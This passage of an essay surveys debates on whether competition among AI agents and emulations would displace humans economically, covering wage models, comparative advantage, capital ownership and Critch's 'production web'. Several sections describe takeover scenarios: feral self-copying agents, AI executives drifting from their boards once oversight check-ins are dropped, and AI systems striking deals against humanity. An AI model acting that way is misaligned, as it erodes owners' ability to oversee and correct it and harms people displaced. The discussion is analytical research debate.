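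Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems in charge of their own development would probably plan it, so selection would still not be blind. That is true but not very reassuring, because the result would then depend on those systems' goals. Guided selection made dogs friendly because the breeders wanted friendly dogs.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI agents could well become domineering, and would be a grave danger to people, if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money. Such agents would be feral, like dogs that have escaped and breed as they please. The two sides mainly disagree about how likely people are to lose control of which agents get copied. Writing the paper made Friederich, who worries more than Boudry about AI in general, less worried about this route to disaster, and made Boudry take it more seriously.

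### Whether the winners would have good lives

If competitive agents replaced people, it would matter whether those agents had lives worth living. Thinkers who take this question seriously usually imagine the agents as computer copies of human minds, called uploads or emulations. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition among such minds could eliminate everything people value.

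In one scenario, uploads start to rent mental abilities. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents an arithmetic module because that is cheaper than keeping the skill. It then rents a better module for language, and finally one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking lose out to more efficient rivals. Eventually, complete minds may disappear, leaving modules that trade with each other.

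Bostrom doubts that such a collection would be conscious, just as most people doubt that a company can feel pain beyond what its employees feel. The society might have very advanced technology and great wealth, but nobody to enjoy them. Bostrom would consider this a disaster because none of the machines had experiences, not because they ran on silicon.

In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. People spend time on jokes, music, friendship and sport partly because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Those activities may bring no such advantage to a mind that reproduces by copying itself.

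Play and art might survive as ways to show off, as the peacock's tail does. Bostrom is sceptical, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Such minds could also prove their abilities with fewer resources. Banks already judge borrowers by their accounts rather than by whether they wear an expensive watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.

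Bostrom does not predict either outcome. His paper addresses people who trust evolution because it has gone well so far, and argues that some of this success may have been luck, since only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have observers to look back on it. *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that growth usually benefits whoever is driving it until something else does the job better. Chickens gained food, shelter and numbers from human farming before people put them in factory farms. If this is right, we would expect roughly the same two centuries of human progress whether or not people are about to be displaced, so that progress is weak evidence either way.

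Minds that still enjoy life could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying, or by surviving in comfort with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. Bostrom would call even the second outcome a disaster, because the resources they failed to get could have supported many more good lives. He suggests taxing the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidising minds that enjoy life. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he concludes that only some form of global authority could sustain these policies.

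Robin Hanson, also an economist at George Mason, describes a similar world with much less alarm. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, emulations called ems do nearly all the work. If an em earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, its owner can make another and keep $9 an hour. Others do the same until there are so many ems that the wage falls to about $1. This is a subsistence wage, which for an em covers only computing power, energy and cooling. Ems therefore work most of the time, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task.

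Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that most humans and animals in history have lived near subsistence. Ems would also escape much of what makes poverty miserable, since they need not feel hunger, illness or exhaustion. Their work would often be interesting, and they could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement. Being poor would carry little shame because most ems would be poor.

Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, rejected this picture in a review for Econlib (2016). He argued that parents would not be comforted to hear that their child faced the same poverty as nearly every animal that ever lived. He also asked why owners would not threaten ems with pain to make them work harder. Hanson's answer is that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would leave,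 and that fear of execution very effectively motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave.

Caplan also makes a more hopeful argument in his review, similar to Boudry and Friederich's. He thinks owners would copy the most docile and hard-working people they could find, so ems would be no danger to anyone. Without that docility, he thinks the danger would be large, because ems run so much faster than people. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure that year would be around 40%.

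Hanson's values partly explain his calm. In an Econlib exchange (2016), Caplan asked him to rate several futures from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI of any kind and eventually go extinct, and 5 to one that reaches the age of em. He lowered the 5 only to 4.9 if biological humans died out a year into that age. Few people would lower it so little for the death of everyone they know. Hanson stressed that his book is about facts and doesn't rely on these values.

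On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people would lose control of the future's values even if nobody built AI. Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and both kinds of change are likely to speed up, so distant human descendants would have alien values anyway. This makes AI less exceptional, but it doesn't show that such a change in values is acceptable. Slow cultural change also leaves the older generation alive, and Hanson concedes that people's property may not be safe if change becomes very fast.

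Bostrom and Hanson agree that competition could drive the incomes of digital minds down to subsistence. They differ mainly over how human those minds would remain. Scott Alexander sides with Bostrom on Slate Star Codex, and expects that minds able to edit themselves would remove love, art and hobbies, because none of these maximises output. Hanson counters that no known part of the brain produces self-awareness and could be cut out while the rest kept working. If brains can't be taken apart in this way, digital copies of them would keep most of what makes human life worthwhile. But this argument applies only to copies of human brains, so it doesn't cover the AI agents that companies now use.

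## The view that trade keeps human work worth paying for

Hanson's ems earn very little because their owners can always copy another worker. Some economics writers expect people to do much better, even alongside AI that outperforms them at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith compares AI to an investor who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

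The secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, which means the secretary gives up less by typing than the investor would, even though the investor types faster. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, including people who are worse than AI at every task.

Many readers thought Smith was promising that people would have good jobs no matter how capable AI became. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he explained that he had only said this was possible, and that it depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people.

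### How scarce computing time protects wages

Smith's main example of such a limit is computing time. The invented figures below use his example of medicine and electrical engineering. AI is better than people at both, but the computing time to run it is limited.

| In one hour | Patients seen | or circuits designed |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 5 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

For each patient it sees, an AI system gives up four circuits it could have designed, while a person gives up only one. Suppose there are ten hours of computing time, ten hours of human time and ten patients. If AI sees the patients, it spends two hours on them and designs 160 circuits in the other eight, while people design 10, for a total of 170. If people see the patients instead, AI designs 200 circuits, which is 30 more with the same number of patients seen.

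If a circuit sells for $10, an hour of computing time spent on circuits earns $200. A clinic that wants AI to see a patient must therefore pay $40 for a fifth of an hour of computing time, so it will pay a person up to $40 for the same visit. Smith adds that if AI made society extremely rich, customers might readily pay $300 for a haircut.

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that less skilled workers have already faced similar competition. Over the past three centuries, growing populations and better transport made them compete with many millions of people who were better at every job, yet their incomes rose. Workers as a whole have also received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, even though machines took over most of the tasks that people did in 1800.

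But those competitors were also people, so they couldn't keep working for less than the cost of food and housing. In a follow-up, *What About The Horses?* (2025), Tabarrok conceded that incomes had risen mainly because technology and capital grew faster than the number of workers, rather than because of comparative advantage.

### Why trade does not guarantee a living wage

Comparative advantage means that people and AI can produce more by trading than by working separately, but it doesn't guarantee that people can live on what they earn. Suppose computing time becomes so plentiful that a circuit sells for 10 cents. An hour of computing time then earns $2, AI can see a patient for 40 cents, and no clinic will pay a person more than that for the visit. People still have a comparative advantage in seeing patients, and their pay for a visit still buys up to four circuits, but whether they can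 live on that pay depends on the price of food.

Barnett (2025), in the Epoch AI newsletter *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that although people can always find work if they accept a low enough wage, that wage may be too low to live on. In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve and the resulting shortage of labor pushes wages back up. But if an AI worker costs less to run than a person costs to feed, human wages can stay below subsistence.

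Smith had already answered readers who thought computing would become too cheap for his argument to work. He said that more AI makes society richer, which increases demand for AI and makes its time more valuable. This explains why computing time would never be free, but it could still be cheap. If any company can supply another hour for $2, nobody can charge $200 for long. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has the same ceiling in a formal model, where the workers AI can replace earn exactly what the AI costs while firms are switching to it.

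High wages therefore require something to keep computing time scarce. Smith points to the cost of chip factories, which doubles about every four years according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law. But computing can still get cheaper if a factory that costs twice as much produces more than twice as much of it.

Horses also had a comparative advantage. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, compared with 10 for the tractor. A farmer with three acres to plough can therefore give one to the horse and have the tractor haul another 10 ton-miles. But if that hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without the horse.

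For a long time, new technology did not reduce the demand for horses. Railways put most long-distance coaches out of business, yet the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, partly because goods still had to get to and from the stations. Then engines became able to do practically every job a horse could do. By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen by 85%. Hay had become much cheaper, but owners still had to pay for stables and for people to look after the horses.

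Tabarrok replies that engines were better than horses by about the same margin at every job horses did, whereas AI might be a thousand times better than people at programming and only twice as good at economics. People could specialise in work where the gap is small. Unlike horses, they can also use new tools, as farmers use tractors.

The comparison is less reassuring than Tabarrok suggests. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses in some jobs, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. These differences between horses and tractors delayed the horses' decline but didn't prevent it. People's ability to use tools is a better reason for hope, if a person with tools can still do something that AI can't do more cheaply alone.

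### What happens to wages as AI workers multiply

Barnett uses a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. Barnett assumes that AI can replace people in any job, so L counts AI workers as well as people.

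A competitive firm keeps hiring until one more worker adds only as much output as the worker costs. The wage therefore equals the extra output from a little more labour, which is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ

Because a is less than 1, more labour lowers the wage, while more capital or better technology raises it. To include land, we multiply output by Wᶜ, where W is the fixed amount of land and c is its share of income. The table shows three cases when a is 0.6.

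| What grows a hundredfold | b | c | New wage, if it was $50,000 | Rise in A that would cancel the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 0.4 | 0 | $7,900 | 6.3 times |
| Labour and capital | 0.4 | 0 | $50,000 | None needed |
| Labour and capital, but not land | 0.35 | 0.05 | $39,700 | 1.26 times |

In the first case, the wage falls to about 0.16 of its previous level (100 to the power −0.4) because too many workers share the same factories and roads. But the return on capital becomes 16 times as high, so investors have a strong reason to build more. How long wages stay low depends on how fast they can build. Barnett notes that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would take an enormous effort and many permits.

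Once capital catches up, as in the second case, each worker has as much equipment as before and the wage returns to its earlier level. But because 99 of every 100 workers are now AI systems, people's wages fall as a share of national income, from 60% to 0.6%.

The fixed supply of land lowers the wage by only 21% in the third case, and even a millionfold increase in labour and capital would only halve it. The price of land is the larger problem. Landowners still receive 5% of income, but the economy is 79 times as large, so rents are 79 times as high. An hour's wage now rents a hundredth as much land as before. Better technology doesn't change that ratio in this model, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion, though it can raise the yield of each acre.

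Technical progress can offset the fall in the wage. If the hundredfold growth took 20 years, technology would have to improve by about 9.6% a year to keep the wage steady in the first case, but only 1.2% in the third. Barnett thinks AI could speed up innovation enough to keep wages steady or rising for many years. He doesn't expect this to last, since even 1% growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

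Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. The limits of physics can't justify dates this close, since 1% annual growth multiplies productivity by only 2.7 over a century. The odds depend on whether AI workers multiply faster than capital grows and technology improves, and Barnett doesn't estimate those rates. He also stresses that people could live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity if their wages collapsed.

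The result would reverse if AI counted as capital. A hundredfold increase in capital, with labour unchanged, would multiply the wage by 6.3. But AI will act like capital, as earlier machines did, only if some work still requires people.

### When machines take over the last human tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines take over the simplest first. The tasks depend on each other, so a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. If machines can do everything in a hospital except make the final diagnosis, the people who make it become very valuable.

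Automation therefore raises wages by making the economy more productive, but also lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. In one of the paper's examples, capital could do ten times as much work as the human workforce. Wages rise until machines can do around 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Once machines can do 91%, there are more than enough people for the remaining tasks, and a person earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

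More capital can make workers scarce again relative to capital, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the paper's illustrative values, wages collapse if automation removes more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep growing, but faster automation slows their growth. Below 9%, faster automation makes wages grow faster.

If machines eventually learn every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save and invest. When full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks, but some remain very hard to automate. Wages collapse at first and start to recover around the ninth year, after investment has caught up.

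The most important assumption is whether there will always be tasks that only people can do, but such tasks aren't enough to keep wages rising. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even though such tasks never run out. When they instead let AI automate research, technology improves so fast that wages rise along with output. They don't combine the two effects, so the model doesn't show which would be stronger.

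### Wages set by the computing power people save

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo considers what happens after AI can do all the work. If AI only designed circuits and people only grew food, the supply of circuits would keep growing while the supply of food stayed the same. The economy would do better to use some AI for farming too, although trade theory might suggest that people and AI should each specialise. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's theory of trade never required complete specialisation. A very large country can make both goods, and its costs then set the prices for its small partner.

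AI's costs set wages in the same way. People earn the value of the computing power their work saves. In the earlier example, a person who sees one patient an hour saves a fifth of an hour of computing time, so the hourly wage is a fifth of the price of an hour of computing time. The same person would save only a twentieth of an hour by designing circuits.

This partly answers Tabarrok. In Restrepo's model, AI can be much better at some tasks than at others, and people specialise in the work where they save the most computing power. That makes them better off than they would be in other jobs, but their wages still don't keep growing with the economy.

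Yet Restrepo is more optimistic than Barnett about the level of wages. He imagines sending a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they live and work as before. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If they were earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, and in a competitive market someone would already have found a way to do so. Workers as a group must therefore earn at least as much as before AI, though some can still lose.

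The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and the AI economy might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help increase their supply.

The speed of the change also depends on what limits AI. If the limit is computing power, as in Smith's argument, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly remove the last scarce use of a skill and cut the wages of everyone who has it.

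Restrepo's paper says that even in the long run, AI may not automate "much of today's work" because that work isn't important enough. Fortune (2026) reported this more strongly, as a conclusion that AI won't automate most human work. The paper also gives a less comforting reason why firms would leave such work to people, which is that so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low for automation to be worthwhile.

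### When stronger agents trade only with each other

In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the theory of trade altogether. In their model, agents buy from each other or from themselves with a fixed stock of money, and each tries to maximize its long-run benefit per round. An agent that buys from others gets its money back only if they buy something from it.

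With two agents, trade is worth continuing only if it at least doubles the benefit that each gets from a dollar. Suppose there is $100 in total. If each agent spends everything on the other's goods, each has $50 to spend per round. An agent that stops buying while the other continues will eventually hold the whole $100, which it can spend on its own goods. Spending $50 on the other's goods must therefore benefit it at least as much as spending $100 on its own.

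The paper then considers two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person, so the AI agents never buy from people. Any money that people spend on AI never comes back to them. People therefore trade only among themselves and gain nothing from AI, however capable it is.

The result depends on the model's assumption that each dollar buys a fixed amount. In an ordinary market, people who couldn't sell their work would lower the price until someone bought it, which is how a less productive country manages to export. The model also has no distinct goods in which people could specialise, so it leaves out comparative advantage rather than refuting it. Cai and colleagues plan to add different products and a growing money supply.

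People in this model are no worse off than if AI didn't exist, much like the workers in Restrepo's zone. They might be worse off if they had to compete with AI for land and energy, which Smith now considers the main economic danger. He compares it to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and to India in the late 1800s, where cash crops may have worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, people far away could pay more than local people.

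Smith expects most governments to step in before AI causes anyone to starve, and suggests laws that limit how much land and energy data centres can use. Such limits would also make computing time scarcer, which would support wages. But people's livelihoods would then depend on a political decision as well as on trade.

### Work that people want from other people

AI can't compete for a job if the customer wants a person to do it. Tabarrok expects people to spend much of what AI saves them on goods and services that are still hard to automate, including handmade luxuries. Google made research much cheaper, but people spend the gains on things like restaurants and healthcare rather than on Google.

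Restrepo doubts that this preference for human workers will always hold. A therapist who is available at any hour, never gets tired and knows a patient perfectly might be worth more than human warmth. Parents of a sick child would probably accept a better diagnosis from a machine. Korinek and Suh think that people may want human priests and judges long after AI can do these jobs, but that this could change if AI judges prove much fairer or robots become hard to tell from people.

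Laws could reserve some jobs for people, but the economy would produce less. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible. Wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have. There is no such loss if customers freely choose human work, because they get what they want.

Suppose wages make up 60% of national income, the economy then grows tenfold, and people can earn money only from work that customers want a person to do. Customers would have to spend 6% of their income on this work to keep total pay the same, and 60% to keep wages' share of national income the same. Spending 6% seems achievable if people still value live music, sport and personal care, though researchers have only begun to measure in experiments how much extra buyers will pay for human work. Even if total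 pay held steady, higher rents could reduce what it buys.

The money would also have to reach most workers. Fans can all watch the same few athletes, so a large market for human performance could still employ very few people. Horses still do the jobs that require a horse, such as racing and pony rides, but these jobs support only a small fraction of the number of horses there once were.

Human workers have one advantage that horses lacked, because their customers are also human and may pay extra for a human waiter. That advantage lasts only as long as people have money to spend. If most income went to AI systems that kept their earnings, there would be little reason to expect those systems to pay extra for human service.

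## The view that capital ownership and aligned AI protect people

On this view, people are safe as long as they own capital and AI reliably does what its owners want. They could lose their wages and still live well if they owned the companies that no longer employ them. For example, a couple with enough shares in an automated shipping line doesn't need anyone to hire them.

### An automated firm that still pays its shareholders

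Paul Christiano made this case to Critch in the discussion below Critch's essay on the production web. Christiano accepted most of the economics. A firm whose AI serves its shareholders would also replace its staff, deal with other automated firms at machine speed, and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would then pass the proceeds to its owners. Christiano couldn't see what would stop it, since competition forces a firm to produce efficiently but doesn't determine who gets the profits.

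In Critch's story, food and oxygen run out while factories still get electricity. Christiano argued that AI systems working for people would put as much effort into securing food as into securing electricity, and that an AI chief executive that saw a catastrophe coming would warn its board.

Critch replied that competition could erode an AI's alignment. At first, the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the board's wishes. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. This is a bargaining failure, because every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they cannot reach or enforce an agreement to do so.

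Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. An aligned AI would hand over the money when its owners asked for it, even if nobody had been checking on it.

Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and worries that small shortfalls multiply. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people care about, practically nothing would be left (0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But this assumes that the errors don't offset one another and that nobody corrects them, and owners who can still replace the AI can correct many of them.

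One participant suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and competition caused the rest of the problem. If a check-in takes as much work as a large part of the original training, the developers never solved alignment.

Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, pointed out that governments would be involved too, since a handful of them have authority over the leading AI and chip companies. He expected them to change course if their AI advisers honestly told them that the present one would kill everyone, including the leaders themselves, much as they have avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom on control of AI this century until humanity died out, and about a 3% chance that a single AI system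 would take over the world, though he did not base either estimate on a model.

Christiano's argument about the individual firm is stronger, because paying a dividend doesn't slow down any decision. But it leaves the firm with less to reinvest, so a rival that pays no dividends might eventually outgrow it.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano generalised the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player can't have a winning strategy in certain games where an extra move can never hurt. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it.

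Christiano assumes that whatever a misaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. If people and their aligned AI systems start with 90% of the world's resources, they should end up with roughly 90% of the influence. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants concert halls both benefit from acquiring factories first and deciding later how to use them.

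The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an AI which defers to its owner will also defer to the owner's mistakes. For example, an owner might reject a profitable plan because it is too subtle to understand, while a misaligned AI with no owner would carry it out. Christiano replied that the owner only needs to ask the AI to make money and to keep the owner in control of it. Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano had used much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment, when he argued that such AI would be safe. Christiano explained that the narrow systems are a step in training, and that the AI people finally use should know as much about valuable resources as any misaligned AI does.

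Christiano also warns that even if alignment is easy, people might hand their resources to some AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, and never try to keep control.

Strategy stealing also works less well when a contest could destroy everything. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai gives an example with two equally strong sides, A and B. Side A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and the destruction of both at 0. Side B values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0.

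A moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. If A waits, B gets the same options, and if both wait, each has an even chance of winning. B would attack, since attacking is worth 1.8 to it on average and waiting is worth 1.5. Waiting is therefore worth 1.2 to A, while attacking is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2. A surrenders because it cares what happens if it loses. People who would rather live under a rival than die are in the same position.

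### What it costs to keep human values

To test the idea that competition eliminates human values, Shulman considered the most extreme contest he could think of, a race to settle other galaxies. One civilisation, the Eudaimonians, wants to fill the universe with happy lives. The other, the Locusts, wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out robotic probes that build more probes wherever they land.

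The Eudaimonians could expand as single-mindedly as the Locusts and postpone the happy lives until they had reached the last galaxy. Their probes would only have to carry an instruction to stop expanding eventually. Each probe needs a vast store of technical knowledge anyway, so Shulman guessed that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

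The expansion of our universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race ends long before this tiny handicap matters, though it would eventually decide the race in an endless universe. Shulman also expects digital error correction to keep the probes from losing the instruction along the way.

Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation with enough foresight and self-control. Another reader objected that the settlers might have to spend everything they had on defence. The argument also relies on postponing nearly all consumption, which people on Earth can't do because they have to eat.

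### Owners who spend and owners who only reinvest

Suppose an owner starts with wealth W, earns a return g each year, and spends a fixed amount C at the end of each year. Next year's wealth is then (1 + g) times this year's, minus C. Wealth of exactly C/g stays constant, because the return just covers the spending. Anything above C/g compounds at the full rate:

wealth after t years = C/g + (W − C/g) × (1 + g)ᵗ

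A rival who starts with the same wealth and spends nothing has W × (1 + g)ᵗ. As the years pass, the first term becomes too small to matter, and the owner's wealth as a share of the rival's approaches:

(W − C/g) ÷ W = 1 − C/(gW)

For an owner who earns 10% a year and spends $40,000, C/g is $400,000.

| Starting wealth | Long-run wealth as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | None: the money runs out in year 15 |
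| $400,000 | Falls towards zero, but the owner always has $400,000 |
| $500,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | 60% |
| $10 million | 96% |

An owner who starts with more than C/g can therefore keep spending without being ruined. The owner at first falls behind a rival who never spends anything, but then keeps pace. Anyone who starts with less than C/g will run out of money however well the economy does, and many people have far less than $400,000.

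Faster growth helps owners if it raises the return on their capital. At a 30% annual return, $133,333 covers the same $40,000 of yearly spending forever, and the share of a millionaire's return left after that spending rises from 60% to 87%.

Owners need more capital if living costs rise. If costs start at C a year and grow at rate h, an owner earning a return of g needs C/(g − h) to cover them indefinitely. With a 10% return and costs that start at $40,000 and rise 6% a year, that is $1 million. If costs rise as fast as wealth, no fixed sum is enough, and $1 million lasts about 25 years. This could happen to renters, because in Barnett's model with fixed land, rents rise with the size of the economy. Owning a home removes much of this risk.

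In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson discusses the worry that other people's richer descendants will outbid one's own for sea views. There is less competition if those richer descendants prefer mountains. Hanson thinks modest savings today, with secure property rights later, could keep many descendants alive beside much richer neighbours, but this depends on how much those neighbours want the land that grows food.

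The outcome changes if owners spend a fixed fraction of their income, so that they spend more as they get richer. Suppose an owner and a rival start with equal wealth, and the rival reinvests everything. By the time the rival is 100 times richer, an owner who reinvests half is about 10 times richer and has a tenth of the rival's wealth. An owner who reinvests only 10% is 1.6 times richer and has 1.6% of the rival's wealth. Over time, the owner's wealth shrinks towards zero relative to the rival's, even though the owner keeps getting richer.

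This decline is very slow for people who save a lot. Christiano compared someone who reinvests 95% of income with a world that reinvests 99%, and estimated that the person's share would halve while the economy grew 10,000-fold. Compounding the two rates gives a smaller loss of about a third. The economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁵⁰ for the share to fall to 1% of its starting value, which is physically implausible. But most households reinvest far less than 95%, so their share would fall much faster.

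### What markets select for

Christiano asked Critch why people who want only power would outcompete people who want good lives but also invest. The economists Blume and Easley (2006) studied a version of this question in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* They proved that in an economy where people can insure against every possible event, only patience and beliefs determine who survives in the long run, and attitudes to risk make no difference.

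*The Market Organism* (2006), another paper by the two economists, combines patience and accuracy in one number:

survival index = ln β − Σ p × ln(p/q)

The discount factor β measures patience. It is 0.95 for a trader who values a benefit next year at 95% of the same benefit today. The sum covers all possible events. For each event, p is the true probability and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero for a trader with perfectly accurate beliefs and larger for one whose beliefs are further from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning their consumption falls towards zero.

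In the invented example below, each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and the traders bet on the weather.

| Believed chance of a wet year | β | Penalty for wrong beliefs | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0 | −0.051 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0.020 | −0.041 |
| 70% | 0.98 | 0.087 | −0.107 |

The trader who believes 60% outlasts the accurate trader because greater patience more than offsets a small error. In the simplest version of the model, traders spend a fraction 1 − β of their wealth each year, so the accurate trader spends 5% and the patient traders spend 2%. The trader who believes 60% still takes about 65 years to double their wealth relative to the accurate trader's. The trader who believes 70% is just as patient, but their larger error outweighs that advantage, and their wealth relative to the accurate trader's halves about every 12 years.

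If this result carries over to AI, an aligned adviser could keep people from losing their money through bad forecasts, but it couldn't make them patient, because they would still decide how much to spend. A company that reinvests everything has an advantage because it is extremely patient, and someone who loves music could be just as patient.

The result may not carry over, though. Blume and Easley assume that total output stays within fixed limits, and warn that their conclusions may fail if it grows too fast. Their model leaves out theft. They also show that other preferences can affect survival when people can't insure against everything, as is normally the case. For example, hardly anyone can buy insurance that pays out if AI makes their profession worthless.

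### How an efficient market can leave people to starve

Blume and Easley give every trader a steady income. The standard theory of competitive markets similarly assumes that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to trade, trade can't make anyone worse off, so everyone survives. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) drops this assumption and proves that a perfectly competitive market can reach an efficient outcome in which some people starve.

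Their example has farmers who own different amounts of land. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 100 people and 200 acres. Each acre takes a quarter of one person's work and produces one ration, which feeds one person for a year. The land can feed everyone twice over, but farming all of it takes only 50 workers. Forty people own five acres each, and the other 60 own nothing.

If everyone survived, there would be twice as many workers as jobs, so competition would drive the wage to zero and the landless would starve. The market settles only when 50 of them have died and the remaining 10 work for one ration a year. Each landowner gets 4.75 rations.

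Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. This outcome is efficient because the land already produces all it can, so saving the 50 would require the owners to give up some of their rations, though they would still have 3.5 each. The landless can't arrange a better deal among themselves, since they have only their labour and can't grow food without land.

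Coles and Hammond conclude that starvation of this kind is not a market failure. In their example, everyone would survive if land were divided equally or if a tax on rent funded an equal grant to each person. A food subsidy would save nobody, because producers would receive the whole subsidy and the government would tax it back. Private charity might help, but each donor has a reason to leave the giving to others.

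In this example, people who own nothing have no alternative to paid work. Workers in Restrepo's zone without AI would be no better off than the landless farmers if they owned no land. Coles and Hammond admit that their model is static, whereas real famines unfold over time and people migrate or fall ill. Their proof shows that competition and efficiency are not enough to prevent starvation, but it doesn't show that AI will cause it.

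### Whether AI systems would bargain better than people

Critch's boards lose control because they can't agree to keep holding their meetings. Capable AI agents might manage such agreements better. The two firms that dropped their safeguard would both have earned more if both had kept it. If their AI agents could inspect each other's programs, each could commit to keeping the safeguard for as long as the other did.

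One researcher in the discussion with Critch argued that uncooperative AI systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they thought others might do the same, so people could solve alignment first and leave much of the work on cooperation to AI. Critch thinks bargaining deserves more attention now, because companies already have a commercial reason to make AI do what they want, while nobody has as strong a reason to help rivals reach agreements.

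Better bargaining would help the parties to a deal, but not necessarily anyone else. If the accidents in the safeguard example cost the firms nothing and harmed only bystanders, two perfect negotiators would agree to drop the safeguard and earn $10 million each instead of $7 million. Fishing companies that agreed to stop overfishing might also agree to keep wages down.

Critch fears that AI systems will make deals of this kind against humanity as a whole. The parts of each society that maximise production may cooperate easily with one another, because output is a simpler goal than human welfare. Each part does what its own society asks, such as working faster to keep up with rivals, but together they displace people.

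Christiano doubted that they would cooperate so well. A manufacturer that freely shared its methods with foreign rivals would lose money, and market selection would work against it. If it charged them as much as it could, it would be doing what its owners wanted. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but they could do that by being good at business, without sharing a goal.

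The ability to commit can also be dangerous. Another participant imagined governments handing military decisions to AI systems that are well-meaning but not very good at bargaining. Each system commits to strike if the other side crosses some line. The commitments conflict, and a war starts and ends before people can intervene. Shulman thought that AI powerful enough to be given these decisions should be able to foresee such a war and warn its leaders. The participant replied that leaders might trust the AI too much because it had done well at everything else.

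### Whether property rights would last

Savings protect people only while others respect their ownership. When Hanson defended a future based on contracts in *Chalmers Reply #2*, a commenter pointed out that property is just a social convention.

Hanson's main argument is that AI systems will want this convention for themselves. *Prefer Law to Values* compares living beside far more capable robots to choosing a country for retirement. Retirees need low prices and protection from theft, but they don't need the locals to value their skills or share their opinions. Hanson expects that people will live comfortably on their savings if robots settle disputes with people under the same law that robots use among themselves.

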